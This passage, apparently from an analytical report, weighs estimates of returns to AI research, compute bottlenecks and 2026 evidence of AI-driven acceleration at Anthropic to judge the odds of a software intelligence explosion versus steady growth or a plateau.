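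Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming software, and programs that solve logic puzzles. For each field it had only one figure for progress, an average growth rate over several years, and it measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. It started from a deliberately vague prior and updated it on that one figure. All four median estimates were above 1, but Epoch AI couldn't rule out a value below 1 in any field. It puts more weight on the chess result because the chess data are much better.

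One data point can't shift a prior much, so these four results partly reflect the prior the researchers chose. They also measure different kinds of efficiency. The vision figure concerns the computing power needed to train a model, and the reinforcement-learning figure concerns how much practice a model needs. The software loop depends more directly on how much computing power it takes to run a trained model, because that determines how many AI researchers a developer can run on its chips.

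Effort is even harder to measure than progress. For a chess engine, one could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing programs. If efficiency doubles six times while the first group doubles six times and the second doubles three times, r is 1 by the first count and 2 by the second. Erdil and colleagues quote Bloom's group describing the same trouble with the falling price of light. The group gave up on studying it because generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they didn't know how to count all the relevant research.

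The data don't clearly show which measure of effort is best. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure predicted progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect. This doesn't mean that research is useless, because when effort and efficiency both rise smoothly, a model that assumes steady progress can fit the record just as well.

### Language models and the share due to computing power

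*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) updated the estimates for vision and reinforcement learning and added one for language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Only the language model estimate has a 90 per cent interval entirely above 1 (1.07 to 3.21). The other two intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

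Chan and colleagues used these figures to calculate that progress would reach a tenfold pace after about a year and a half. The result depends on λ as well as r. The average λ across the three fields is 1.40, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Most economists expect λ to be 1 or less. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, reaching the tenfold pace takes just over three years. That could still be a takeoff within five years, but a less sudden one.

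Papers also miss most of what happens inside AI companies. Ho and Whitfill therefore made a second estimate from OpenAI's record between 2022 and 2025. Over that period, its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. They guessed that computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, which gives an r of about 0.96.

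This r applies when computing power and labour grow together, but in a software takeoff only labour grows. If labour accounts for a third of effort, and extra labour can partly make up for missing computing power, the relevant r is a third as large, or about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction brings all their estimates below 1. For language models, the interval from 1.07 to 3.21 becomes 0.36 to 1.07. The chance that progress accelerates falls from over 95 per cent to little more than 5 per cent, without any new data on language models.

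The OpenAI figures can't show how much of the progress came from computing power, because staff and computing power both grew throughout the period. The value of r for labour alone would be about 1.3 if staff accounted for all the progress, and zero if computing power did. Ho and Whitfill take the two-thirds figure from how AI companies divide their research budgets, on the theory that a company spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes. That is a sensible starting point, but it assumes competitive markets and well-informed companies.

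The measure of research effort may also be too narrow, because OpenAI borrows ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. If so, counting academic research would lower the growth rate of effort and raise the estimate of r.

### From a measured return to a forecast

Eth and Davidson compared the growth of software efficiency in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that efficiency has probably grown faster, so r probably exceeds 1. In a follow-up also from Forethought, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated a specific figure by starting with r for computer vision and adjusting it for ways in which fully automated AI research would differ.

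| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from the efficiency of training vision models | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper (multiply by 2) | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run (multiply by 1.45) | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines to find new algorithms for (multiply by 9/16) | 1.7 |
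| Developers will have used up some easy improvements by 2030 (subtract 0.5) | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data. The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. OpenAI held performance fixed and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI used a different method and found that it doubled every nine months. Other steps are closer to guesses. The factor for the value of greater capability is about 1.7 based on small machine-learning experiments, or about 2.5 based on studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 throughout would give a final r of 1.02, and using 2.5 would give 1.5.

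As a check, Davidson and Houlden also estimate r using only the cost of running AI, ignoring gains in capability. They get an r between 1 and 2, and think it fairly likely that r exceeds 1 even on this basis. But this estimate leaves out the last three adjustments in the table, which all lower r. Applying them in the same proportions would reduce r to between 0.3 and 0.6. The case for an r above 1 therefore depends heavily on the value assigned to gains in capability.

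The treatment of computing power matters just as much. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter because experiments stop getting more computing power, while Ho and Whitfill reduce r by two-thirds. Davidson and Houlden's second deduction, for the fixed size of the machines, closes most of the gap between the two reductions, but they have already multiplied their starting figure by almost three.

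### Two claims with similar percentages

Davidson and Houlden allow for uncertainty around 1.2 by spreading their credence evenly on a log scale, over values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side. This puts 58 per cent of their credence above 1, which they report as a probability of about 60 per cent that progress at first accelerates after the initial boost from automation.

They also give a probability of about 60 per cent (57 before rounding) that AI makes more than three years' worth of progress in less than one year. This forecast differs from the first figure, which depends only on r, because it comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws four inputs at random.

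| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress from automation | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| How many times the pace doubles if parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To estimate the speed-up, Davidson and Houlden assumed that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher. They based their range on small surveys of AI researchers, a simple economic model and estimates of particular time savings. Most of these gave a speed-up of 10 to 28 times, but they chose a lower middle value because earlier AI systems might already have found the easiest improvements.

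The room for improvement is the least certain input, and Davidson and Houlden call it a "massive remaining uncertainty". To estimate it, they compare the computing power that might train the first fully automated researcher with a rough estimate of what a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They then add possible gains from better data and better learning algorithms than the brain's.

In the simulation, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. Under the simulation's assumptions, half of recent AI progress came from software, and software has been doubling every three months. Three years of total progress is therefore equivalent to six years of progress from software alone, or 24 doublings.

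Either claim can be true without the other. If the initial speed-up is 32 and r stays at 0.8, progress slows from the first day, but it starts so fast that 24 doublings take less than five months. If the initial speed-up is only 2 and r starts at 1.2, progress accelerates until r drops below 1, which happens after a sixth of the doublings between software's starting level and its limits. The pace never comes close to 24 doublings a year.

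Forethought puts the probability of takeoff as defined earlier, ten years' worth of progress within twelve months, at 18 per cent. Neither of the percentages above is an estimate of that probability. In a variant where AI takes over research gradually, the estimate rises to 32 per cent, partly because the simulation begins earlier, with a higher r and more room to improve. The 18 and 32 per cent estimates both assume that full automation has arrived or is on its way, that nobody pauses the research for safety or legal reasons, and that software alone drives progress. They therefore leave out growth in computing power, which would add to progress.

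The simulation can't be used to estimate the chance of a plateau, because its inputs exclude one. Even with all four inputs at their least favourable values, software would double about five times in five years, and a plateau would require fewer than four doublings. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge leaving out the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation. They also leave out the possibility of a new paradigm that speeds up progress, so they expect that they underestimated the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions.

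### Whether labour can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution that their model of compute bottlenecks depends on. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They examined how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. If companies switch heavily between computing power and employees when relative prices change, the two are good substitutes.

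| Version | Elasticity of substitution | Standard error | Standard error allowing for uncertain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research uses computing power of any kind | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

In the first version, computing power became much cheaper and companies bought far more of it per employee, so labour and computing power look like good substitutes. The estimated elasticity is above 1, which leaves the usual threshold for r in place. In the second version, the largest models grew so fast that a full-size experiment became more expensive even as chips became cheaper. Companies still kept up their experiments, as if labour could not replace them. The estimated elasticity is negative, which makes no sense in the model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it were zero, extra researchers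 would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second result depends heavily on one assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each company devoted to research, so they set it at a third of the amount used for training, for every company and every year. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. With a fixed ratio, the number of full-size experiments that each company could run stays constant, whatever happens to prices. Whitfill and Wu say in a footnote that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to final training runs. The exact ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed the same over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

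The first version's estimate isn't robust either. With data from 2020 onwards, the elasticity falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. It falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 implies that a shortage of experiments would eventually hold research back, while one above 1 does not.

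Someone who was unsure about compute bottlenecks should probably still be almost as unsure after reading this paper. Its main contribution is to identify what to measure, namely whether researchers can learn what works in the largest models from much smaller ones.

### Algorithms that need large machines

Estimates of software progress have a related problem. Researchers usually measure software progress as the improvement that growth in computing power can't explain, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power at every model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tests this assumption by training models of different sizes. Compared with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the older LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach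 a higher one. Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, gave about the same saving at every size.

Some of the measured progress therefore came from running a few old ideas on larger machines. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on Gundlach's figures, training efficiency improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. If research effort tripled each year, r is 0.83 for the largest models and 0.37 for small ones. In a software takeoff the machines stop growing, so ideas that help only on larger machines stop adding to progress.

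Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which each advance in algorithms is useful only if computing power rises to match it. With a fixed stock of chips, capabilities would then stop rising. This is one of the few ways that evidence about software returns could support a plateau, but a plateau would still require developers to stop getting more chips or to stop benefiting from them.

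A more optimistic explanation is that companies may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they expected to have them. If their supply of chips were fixed, they and their AI researchers would look for methods that use those chips better, as university laboratories already do. The historical record can't show how well that search would go, because the leading companies have never had to rely on it.

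### Calibrating the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers to estimate whether AI's contribution to research in 2026 is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power. A product above 1 means that it is.

The first is the return to research. They set this at 1 because training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and computing power for experiments. The second is the response of capabilities to better algorithms. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, and assume that a gain in training efficiency helps as much as the same percentage increase in computing power. On past trends, 1 per cent more computing power adds about 0.065 points to a model's score, which gives a response of 6.5 in their units.

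The third number is how much one more point on the index raises the productivity of research as a whole. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. At that threshold, a one-point improvement raises research effort by about 15 per cent, which eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient and adds another point to the index.

Epoch AI's *AI Software Progress* page gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162. Replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra would have to make OpenAI's research about 75 per cent more productive to reach the threshold.

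Cunningham and colleagues have no direct measurement of the third number. They note that Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and that Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent a point. The loop needs 15 per cent to sustain itself, so on these figures it isn't yet self-sustaining. The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it is self-reported and labour is only one input to research. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point.

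However, the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The most recent point may therefore have a larger effect than the average point.

The threshold itself depends on which estimate of software progress one believes. The table keeps their other assumptions and changes only that.

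| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, Gundlach) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models, Gundlach) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times (highest estimate they list) | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9 per cent per point is already enough if the highest estimate is right, but far too small if the lowest is. Chan and colleagues also say that productivity gains are below the threshold but approaching it. They cite this calibration, so their statement is not separate support.

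A product below 1 in 2026 is also weak evidence about what happens after AI reaches human level. People still do much of the research, so a better model improves only part of the process. The takeoff hypothesis is about a time when AI can do nearly all the research. Each improvement should then add more to research than it does now, unless a shortage of computing power prevents it.

### Which measurement matters most

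The same uncertainty dominates Tadepalli's estimate. Tadepalli's model predicts an explosion only if the returns on efficiency and capability both exceed 1. The estimated return is 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate combines METR's time horizons with the distribution of how long research tasks take people.

Efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulated cases. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

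Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Much of that progress may also come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If people have to supply the data, adding more AI researchers will speed up progress less than the historical figures imply.

The errors go in both directions. Chan and colleagues expect the growth of computing power to have inflated estimates of r, since researchers often credit software with gains that larger machines made possible. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these would raise r. Some of the studies also rely on the same few measurements. Forethought draws heavily on the work of Erdil and colleagues, as do Eth and Davidson, and Chan and colleagues use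 the estimates by Ho and Whitfill. Several papers with an r slightly above 1 are therefore much weaker evidence than several independent experiments would be.

### How far the estimates move a prior

How much this evidence should change a prior depends on what the prior was. Someone who expected AI software to behave like the US economy, with an r of about 0.3, should now give an r above 1 a serious chance. Someone who started with no view about r has less to revise. If r lies between 1/4 and 4, spreading probability evenly over 1/r, log r or r gives a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance that r exceeds 1. With the range of 0.4 to 3.6 that Davidson and Houlden chose after reviewing the evidence, the same three spreads give 32, 58 and 81 per cent. The log r figure rises by only 8 points, while the three spreads still differ by almost 50 points.

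A credence near 0.5 that software progress would accelerate on fixed computing power is therefore reasonable, and there is now evidence to support it. The studies support a lower figure for takeoff. Forethought's 18 to 32 per cent is the most relevant estimate. It could be too high if computing power limits research as much as Ho and Whitfill's correction implies, or too low because it leaves out new chips.

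These studies provide almost no evidence about a plateau, because they measure how quickly returns diminish while progress continues. Suppose, for illustration, that takeoff has a 40 per cent chance if r is above 1 and a 5 per cent chance if it is below, and that a plateau has a 5 per cent chance either way because it depends on a ceiling and not on r. Raising the chance that r exceeds 1 from 50 to 58 per cent then raises the chance of takeoff from about 22 to 25 per cent. Lowering it to the 13 per cent from the chess data reduces the chance of takeoff to just under 10 per cent. The chance of a plateau stays at 5 per cent, so an advocate of equal weight who accepts the 58 per cent figure would need separate evidence for a 25 per cent chance of a ceiling just above human level.

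## Experiments and observations of AI doing AI research

Historical estimates of r, the returns to research, are based on research that people did. By 2026, AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research, so researchers can now directly observe how much these systems speed it up.

### Trials of developers at work

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

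The slowdown finding is now out of date. In a follow-up with later models, METR found that programmers from the original trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent less, although neither result ruled out zero effect. Both figures are probably too low, because many participants left out tasks they refused to do without AI, and these were likely to be the tasks where AI helped most. As AI improves, it gets harder to recruit participants willing to work without it.

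The more lasting result is the gap between belief and measurement. The programmers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated its effect by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the fourfold gain they reported would be about 2.7-fold. The error may not be the same size with better tools, but METR (2026) cited the difficulty of getting calibrated answers when it reviewed a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

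Even a perfect trial of this kind would cover only one part of AI research. Someone who writes code twice as fast may still spend most of the week waiting for a training run.

### Experiments that could measure r

When Ho and Whitfill correct for computing power, their estimates of r fall below 1. They think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical statistics, and they propose three kinds of experiment.

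| Experiment | What a result would show |
|---|---|
| Train models with different combinations of algorithms and data | If better data explain most past progress, extra AI researchers will speed it up less |
| Give researchers computing budgets at random and count the improvements they find | If those with small budgets do almost as well, labour can replace experiments |
| Find improvements in small models, then test them in large ones | If they usually carry over, a fixed stock of chips will hold research back less |

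Gundlach and colleagues came closest to the last of these. They trained old and new designs at several sizes and found that some of the gains depended on scale, but their models were far smaller than commercial ones. Nobody appears to have published a trial with randomly assigned computing budgets.

Cost is the main obstacle. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing an idea at the scale of the largest models takes as much computing power as training one of them, which only a few companies can afford. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask those companies to publish data they probably already have, such as how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

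### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

The fullest public figures from inside a company come from Marina Favaro and Jack Clark's essay for Anthropic. In May 2026, Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Favaro and Clark say that the eightfold figure "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. The figure may still be evidence about bottlenecks. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that if every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, that work would limit how much faster coding could raise code output. If the other work used to take half of an engineer's time, output could at most double. An eightfold rise means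 that engineers now do less other work per line, or that many of the extra lines are worth little. Kwa's colleagues disagree about how much this implies for research as a whole.

Anthropic's tests of research skill show a large difference between tasks with a clear score and tasks that need judgement. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to speed it up. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

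In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Ho and Whitfill want to measure this kind of failure, since a software takeoff would be much slower if small-scale discoveries often failed at full size.

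To test judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was rated higher only about 20 per cent of the time. AI is improving at these decisions, but it was still far from replacing a good researcher who is working well.

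Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by September, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads at about a quarter. Shares like this measure who does the work, and they can rise a long way without AI improving any faster if the remaining human tasks limit how fast the research goes.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

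The best evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at the company for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

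On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

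The estimate depends on how the scores are analysed and which models are included. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump at Mythos. The unreleased internal models make that argument much harder to defend.

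METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times its old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But METR thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

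Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, says Anthropic commissioned the report, which appeared shortly before the company offered shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Bot Mutiny says METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Anthropic might well benefit from appearing to accelerate while it sells shares, and it chose what to redact. However, its own public claims had been lower than METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes an August report in which Anthropic said the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". Using the private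 version of that report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's time horizons for software tasks have also been growing faster. Favaro and Clark put the doubling time at roughly four months, down from seven. They also report METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

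Cutting the doubling time from seven months to four makes growth 1.75 times as fast, but this gives the Anthropic estimate little support, because the faster growth seems to have begun too early. In the essay's examples, Claude's time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later (about four and a half doublings), and to 12 hours a year after that (about three). Three models, the last from early 2026, are too few to show a slowdown, but they give no sign that the pace doubled after October 2025.

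### How hard AI must be working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the pace of progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

AI capabilities improve because training runs get bigger and software gets better. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

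Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. To increase that pace two- to threefold, AI has to multiply labour by four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because researchers have already found some of the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from the latest internal models. The two figures are surprisingly close, though the METR trial suggests the staff's estimate may be too high.

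If this is roughly right, it is some evidence against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck. In Whitfill and Wu's model with an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort if computing power for experiments stayed fixed. Software progress could not then have become three times as fast unless Anthropic's computing power for experiments had also grown faster than before. This evidence depends on METR's figures and on Cotra's assumption about how much software contributes, and it comes from a period when the stock of chips was growing. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later, when AI labour has grown another hundredfold.

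### Naam's case for diminishing returns

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and author Ramez Naam (2026) draws a different conclusion from some of the same facts. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that even fully autonomous AI research would not lead to runaway progress, because on current data the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

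Naam argues that benchmark results overstate what AI can do in real research, that large gains on one measure turn into small gains on the next, and that it takes exponentially more resources to keep up the same pace. Ideas get harder to find, so developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

How steep the diminishing returns look depends on the chart's axes. On past trends, each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but it flattens sharply when plotted against compute itself, because starting from one unit, the first 15 points take 9 extra units and the next 15 take 90. Neither chart shows whether AI progress will accelerate, because that depends on how fast AI adds to the resources for research as well as on how fast the resources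 needed for each further gain increase. In Jones's law, for example, ideas get harder to find even when r is above 1.

Naam draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own calibration leaves a much smaller shortfall than Naam's, with a productivity gain of 9 per cent per index point when the loop needs 15 per cent. Less favourable inputs can produce a shortfall as large as Naam's. With the slowest estimate of software progress, the loop needs 42 per cent per point, almost five times the gain staff report. If staff have also overstated their gains by a factor of two, the shortfall is about tenfold. Those inputs are possible, but the slow estimate comes from small models, and large models are the ones that matter here.

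Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of a runaway acceleration. METR's assessment appeared less than six weeks later and drew on unreleased models that he could not have seen. The new evidence weakens his claim but doesn't refute it, because a doubling is not a runaway acceleration. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay, remains agnostic and doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he expects even ordinary progress to make AI superhuman at most things soon.

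A follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (Naam, 2026), considers whether using more agents could make up for weak returns. Naam finds that additional agents solve many problems faster but add little on the hardest ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. This would be a serious problem for a takeoff that relied on a few deep discoveries, but it would matter less if most progress came from many small improvements, as Favaro and Clark believe. The agents that worked on the AI safety problem did well in parallel, but their task had a clear score, which makes parallel work easier.

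Lambert (2026) made a similar argument in March in *Lossy self-improvement*, predicting a year or more of rapid progress but no fast takeoff. A doubled pace in the autumn of 2026 fits that forecast. METR's estimate therefore doesn't prove sceptics of takeoff wrong, and none of them was predicting a plateau.

### Why a doubled pace fits more than one future

Naam and Cotra agree that researchers need ever more help from AI to keep up a faster pace. But one year of faster progress doesn't show how AI's help will grow.

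Suppose that research effort and software efficiency both doubled every year before AI contributed much. This is steady progress under Jones's law with λ and β both equal to 1. AI then doubles research effort overnight, while staff and computing power keep growing as before. The pace of progress immediately doubles in every row of the table. The rows differ only in how much each later doubling of efficiency adds to AI's contribution.

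| Each doubling of efficiency multiplies AI's contribution by | Pace at the start | After one year | After two years | Average over the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no further gain) | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2.9 |

In the top row, the speed-up fades within a few years because the easy ideas run out sooner. In the middle row, it lasts but doesn't grow. In the bottom row, progress reaches ten times its old pace after about two years and four months. The first-year averages of 1.6, 2 and 2.9 all lie within the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR would not find surprising, so we can't use METR's estimate to tell these futures apart.

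Even in the bottom row, acceleration is not self-sustaining, because the pace would stay at 2 if staff and computing power stopped growing. Showing self-sustaining acceleration would require seeing the pace rise while other inputs stayed fixed, or knowing enough about those inputs to subtract their effect. No leading company has held its computing power fixed, and most of the data needed for the subtraction are private or redacted.

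A one-off speed-up could also be much larger than this. The blog essay *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a model in which r is only 0.7, yet full automation brings three and a half years of progress in the first year with no additional computing power. People living through that year would find it hard to believe that the feedback loop was already weakening.

An acceleration before human level also raises the threshold for a takeoff, because the baseline is the average pace of the previous three years. If the pace doubles for the last two of those years, that average is 1.7 times the old pace, and a takeoff requires almost 17 years of progress at the old pace within twelve months.

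### Updating on three hypotheses

These observations can still change the odds between takeoff and plateau. Suppose the evidence is that a leading developer's pace doubles, mostly because of AI, shortly before AI reaches human level. The numbers below are only illustrative, and "steady growth" covers every outcome between takeoff and plateau.

If a takeoff is coming, an early doubling is fairly likely, say 60 per cent, though a takeoff could also begin suddenly when AI learns the last few research tasks. If steady growth is coming, the chance is perhaps 40 per cent, since AI could give research a boost that later fades. If a plateau is coming because progress is gradually approaching a limit, research should already be getting harder for AI to speed up, and the chance might be 10 per cent. An early doubling then favours takeoff over plateau by a likelihood ratio of 6, but over steady growth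 by only 1.5.

| | Takeoff | Steady growth | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting credence | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| After the evidence | 32% | 63% | 5% |
| After the evidence, if reports of a doubling are often wrong | 25% | 61% | 13% |
| After the evidence, if a plateau would come without warning | 27% | 55% | 18% |

Someone who began with equal weight on takeoff and a plateau should now think takeoff is six times as likely as a plateau. Most of the probability taken from a plateau goes to takeoff, but steady growth remains the most likely outcome.

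The third row accounts for redaction and the weaknesses of benchmarks by including a 30 per cent chance that a study like METR's would report a doubling when none has happened. This lowers the likelihood ratio between takeoff and plateau from 6 to about 2.

In the last row, the plateau has a different cause, a hard ceiling just above human level. Such a ceiling might have no effect on research until AI reached it, so a doubling beforehand would be as likely as under steady growth. The ratio between takeoff and plateau is then only 1.5. This case deserves a lot of weight because slowly diminishing returns would not by themselves produce a plateau so soon after human level. The absence of a slowdown becomes stronger evidence against such a ceiling as AI gets closer to human level, but only if the ceiling's effects build up gradually, as in Burtsev's model. Otherwise, the pace of research will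 never give much warning.

Another year of data would do more to distinguish takeoff from steady growth. The second row puts the probability of takeoff at 32 per cent. If a further rise to four times the old pace had a 50 per cent chance before a takeoff, 10 per cent under steady growth and 5 per cent before a plateau, seeing that rise would lift takeoff to 71 per cent. If the chances of the pace staying at twice the old one were 20, 50 and 30 per cent in the same three scenarios, seeing it stay there would lower takeoff to 16 per cent and leave plateau near 4 per cent.

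## What experts, forecasters and scenario reports say

In November 2026, several well-known forecasters changed their minds about AI because of the evidence from inside Anthropic. Their opinions deserve some weight, since they have studied the subject far more closely than most people who say "fifty-fifty". But a forecast helps to choose between takeoff and plateau only if it is about what happens after AI reaches human level, and most published forecasts are about when AI will reach that level. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2028 followed by ten years of stagnation, or in 2080 followed by a takeoff within months.

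### Dates and speeds

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed AI researchers in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050. The median estimate of the chance that machines would greatly surpass people was 10 per cent within two years of reaching that level and 75 per cent within thirty.

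The most recent large survey to ask about an intelligence explosion dates from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Only about 300 of them were asked how likely it was that the following argument was broadly correct: once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. About 30 per cent called it likely or quite likely, about a quarter chose "about even chance", and just under half called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

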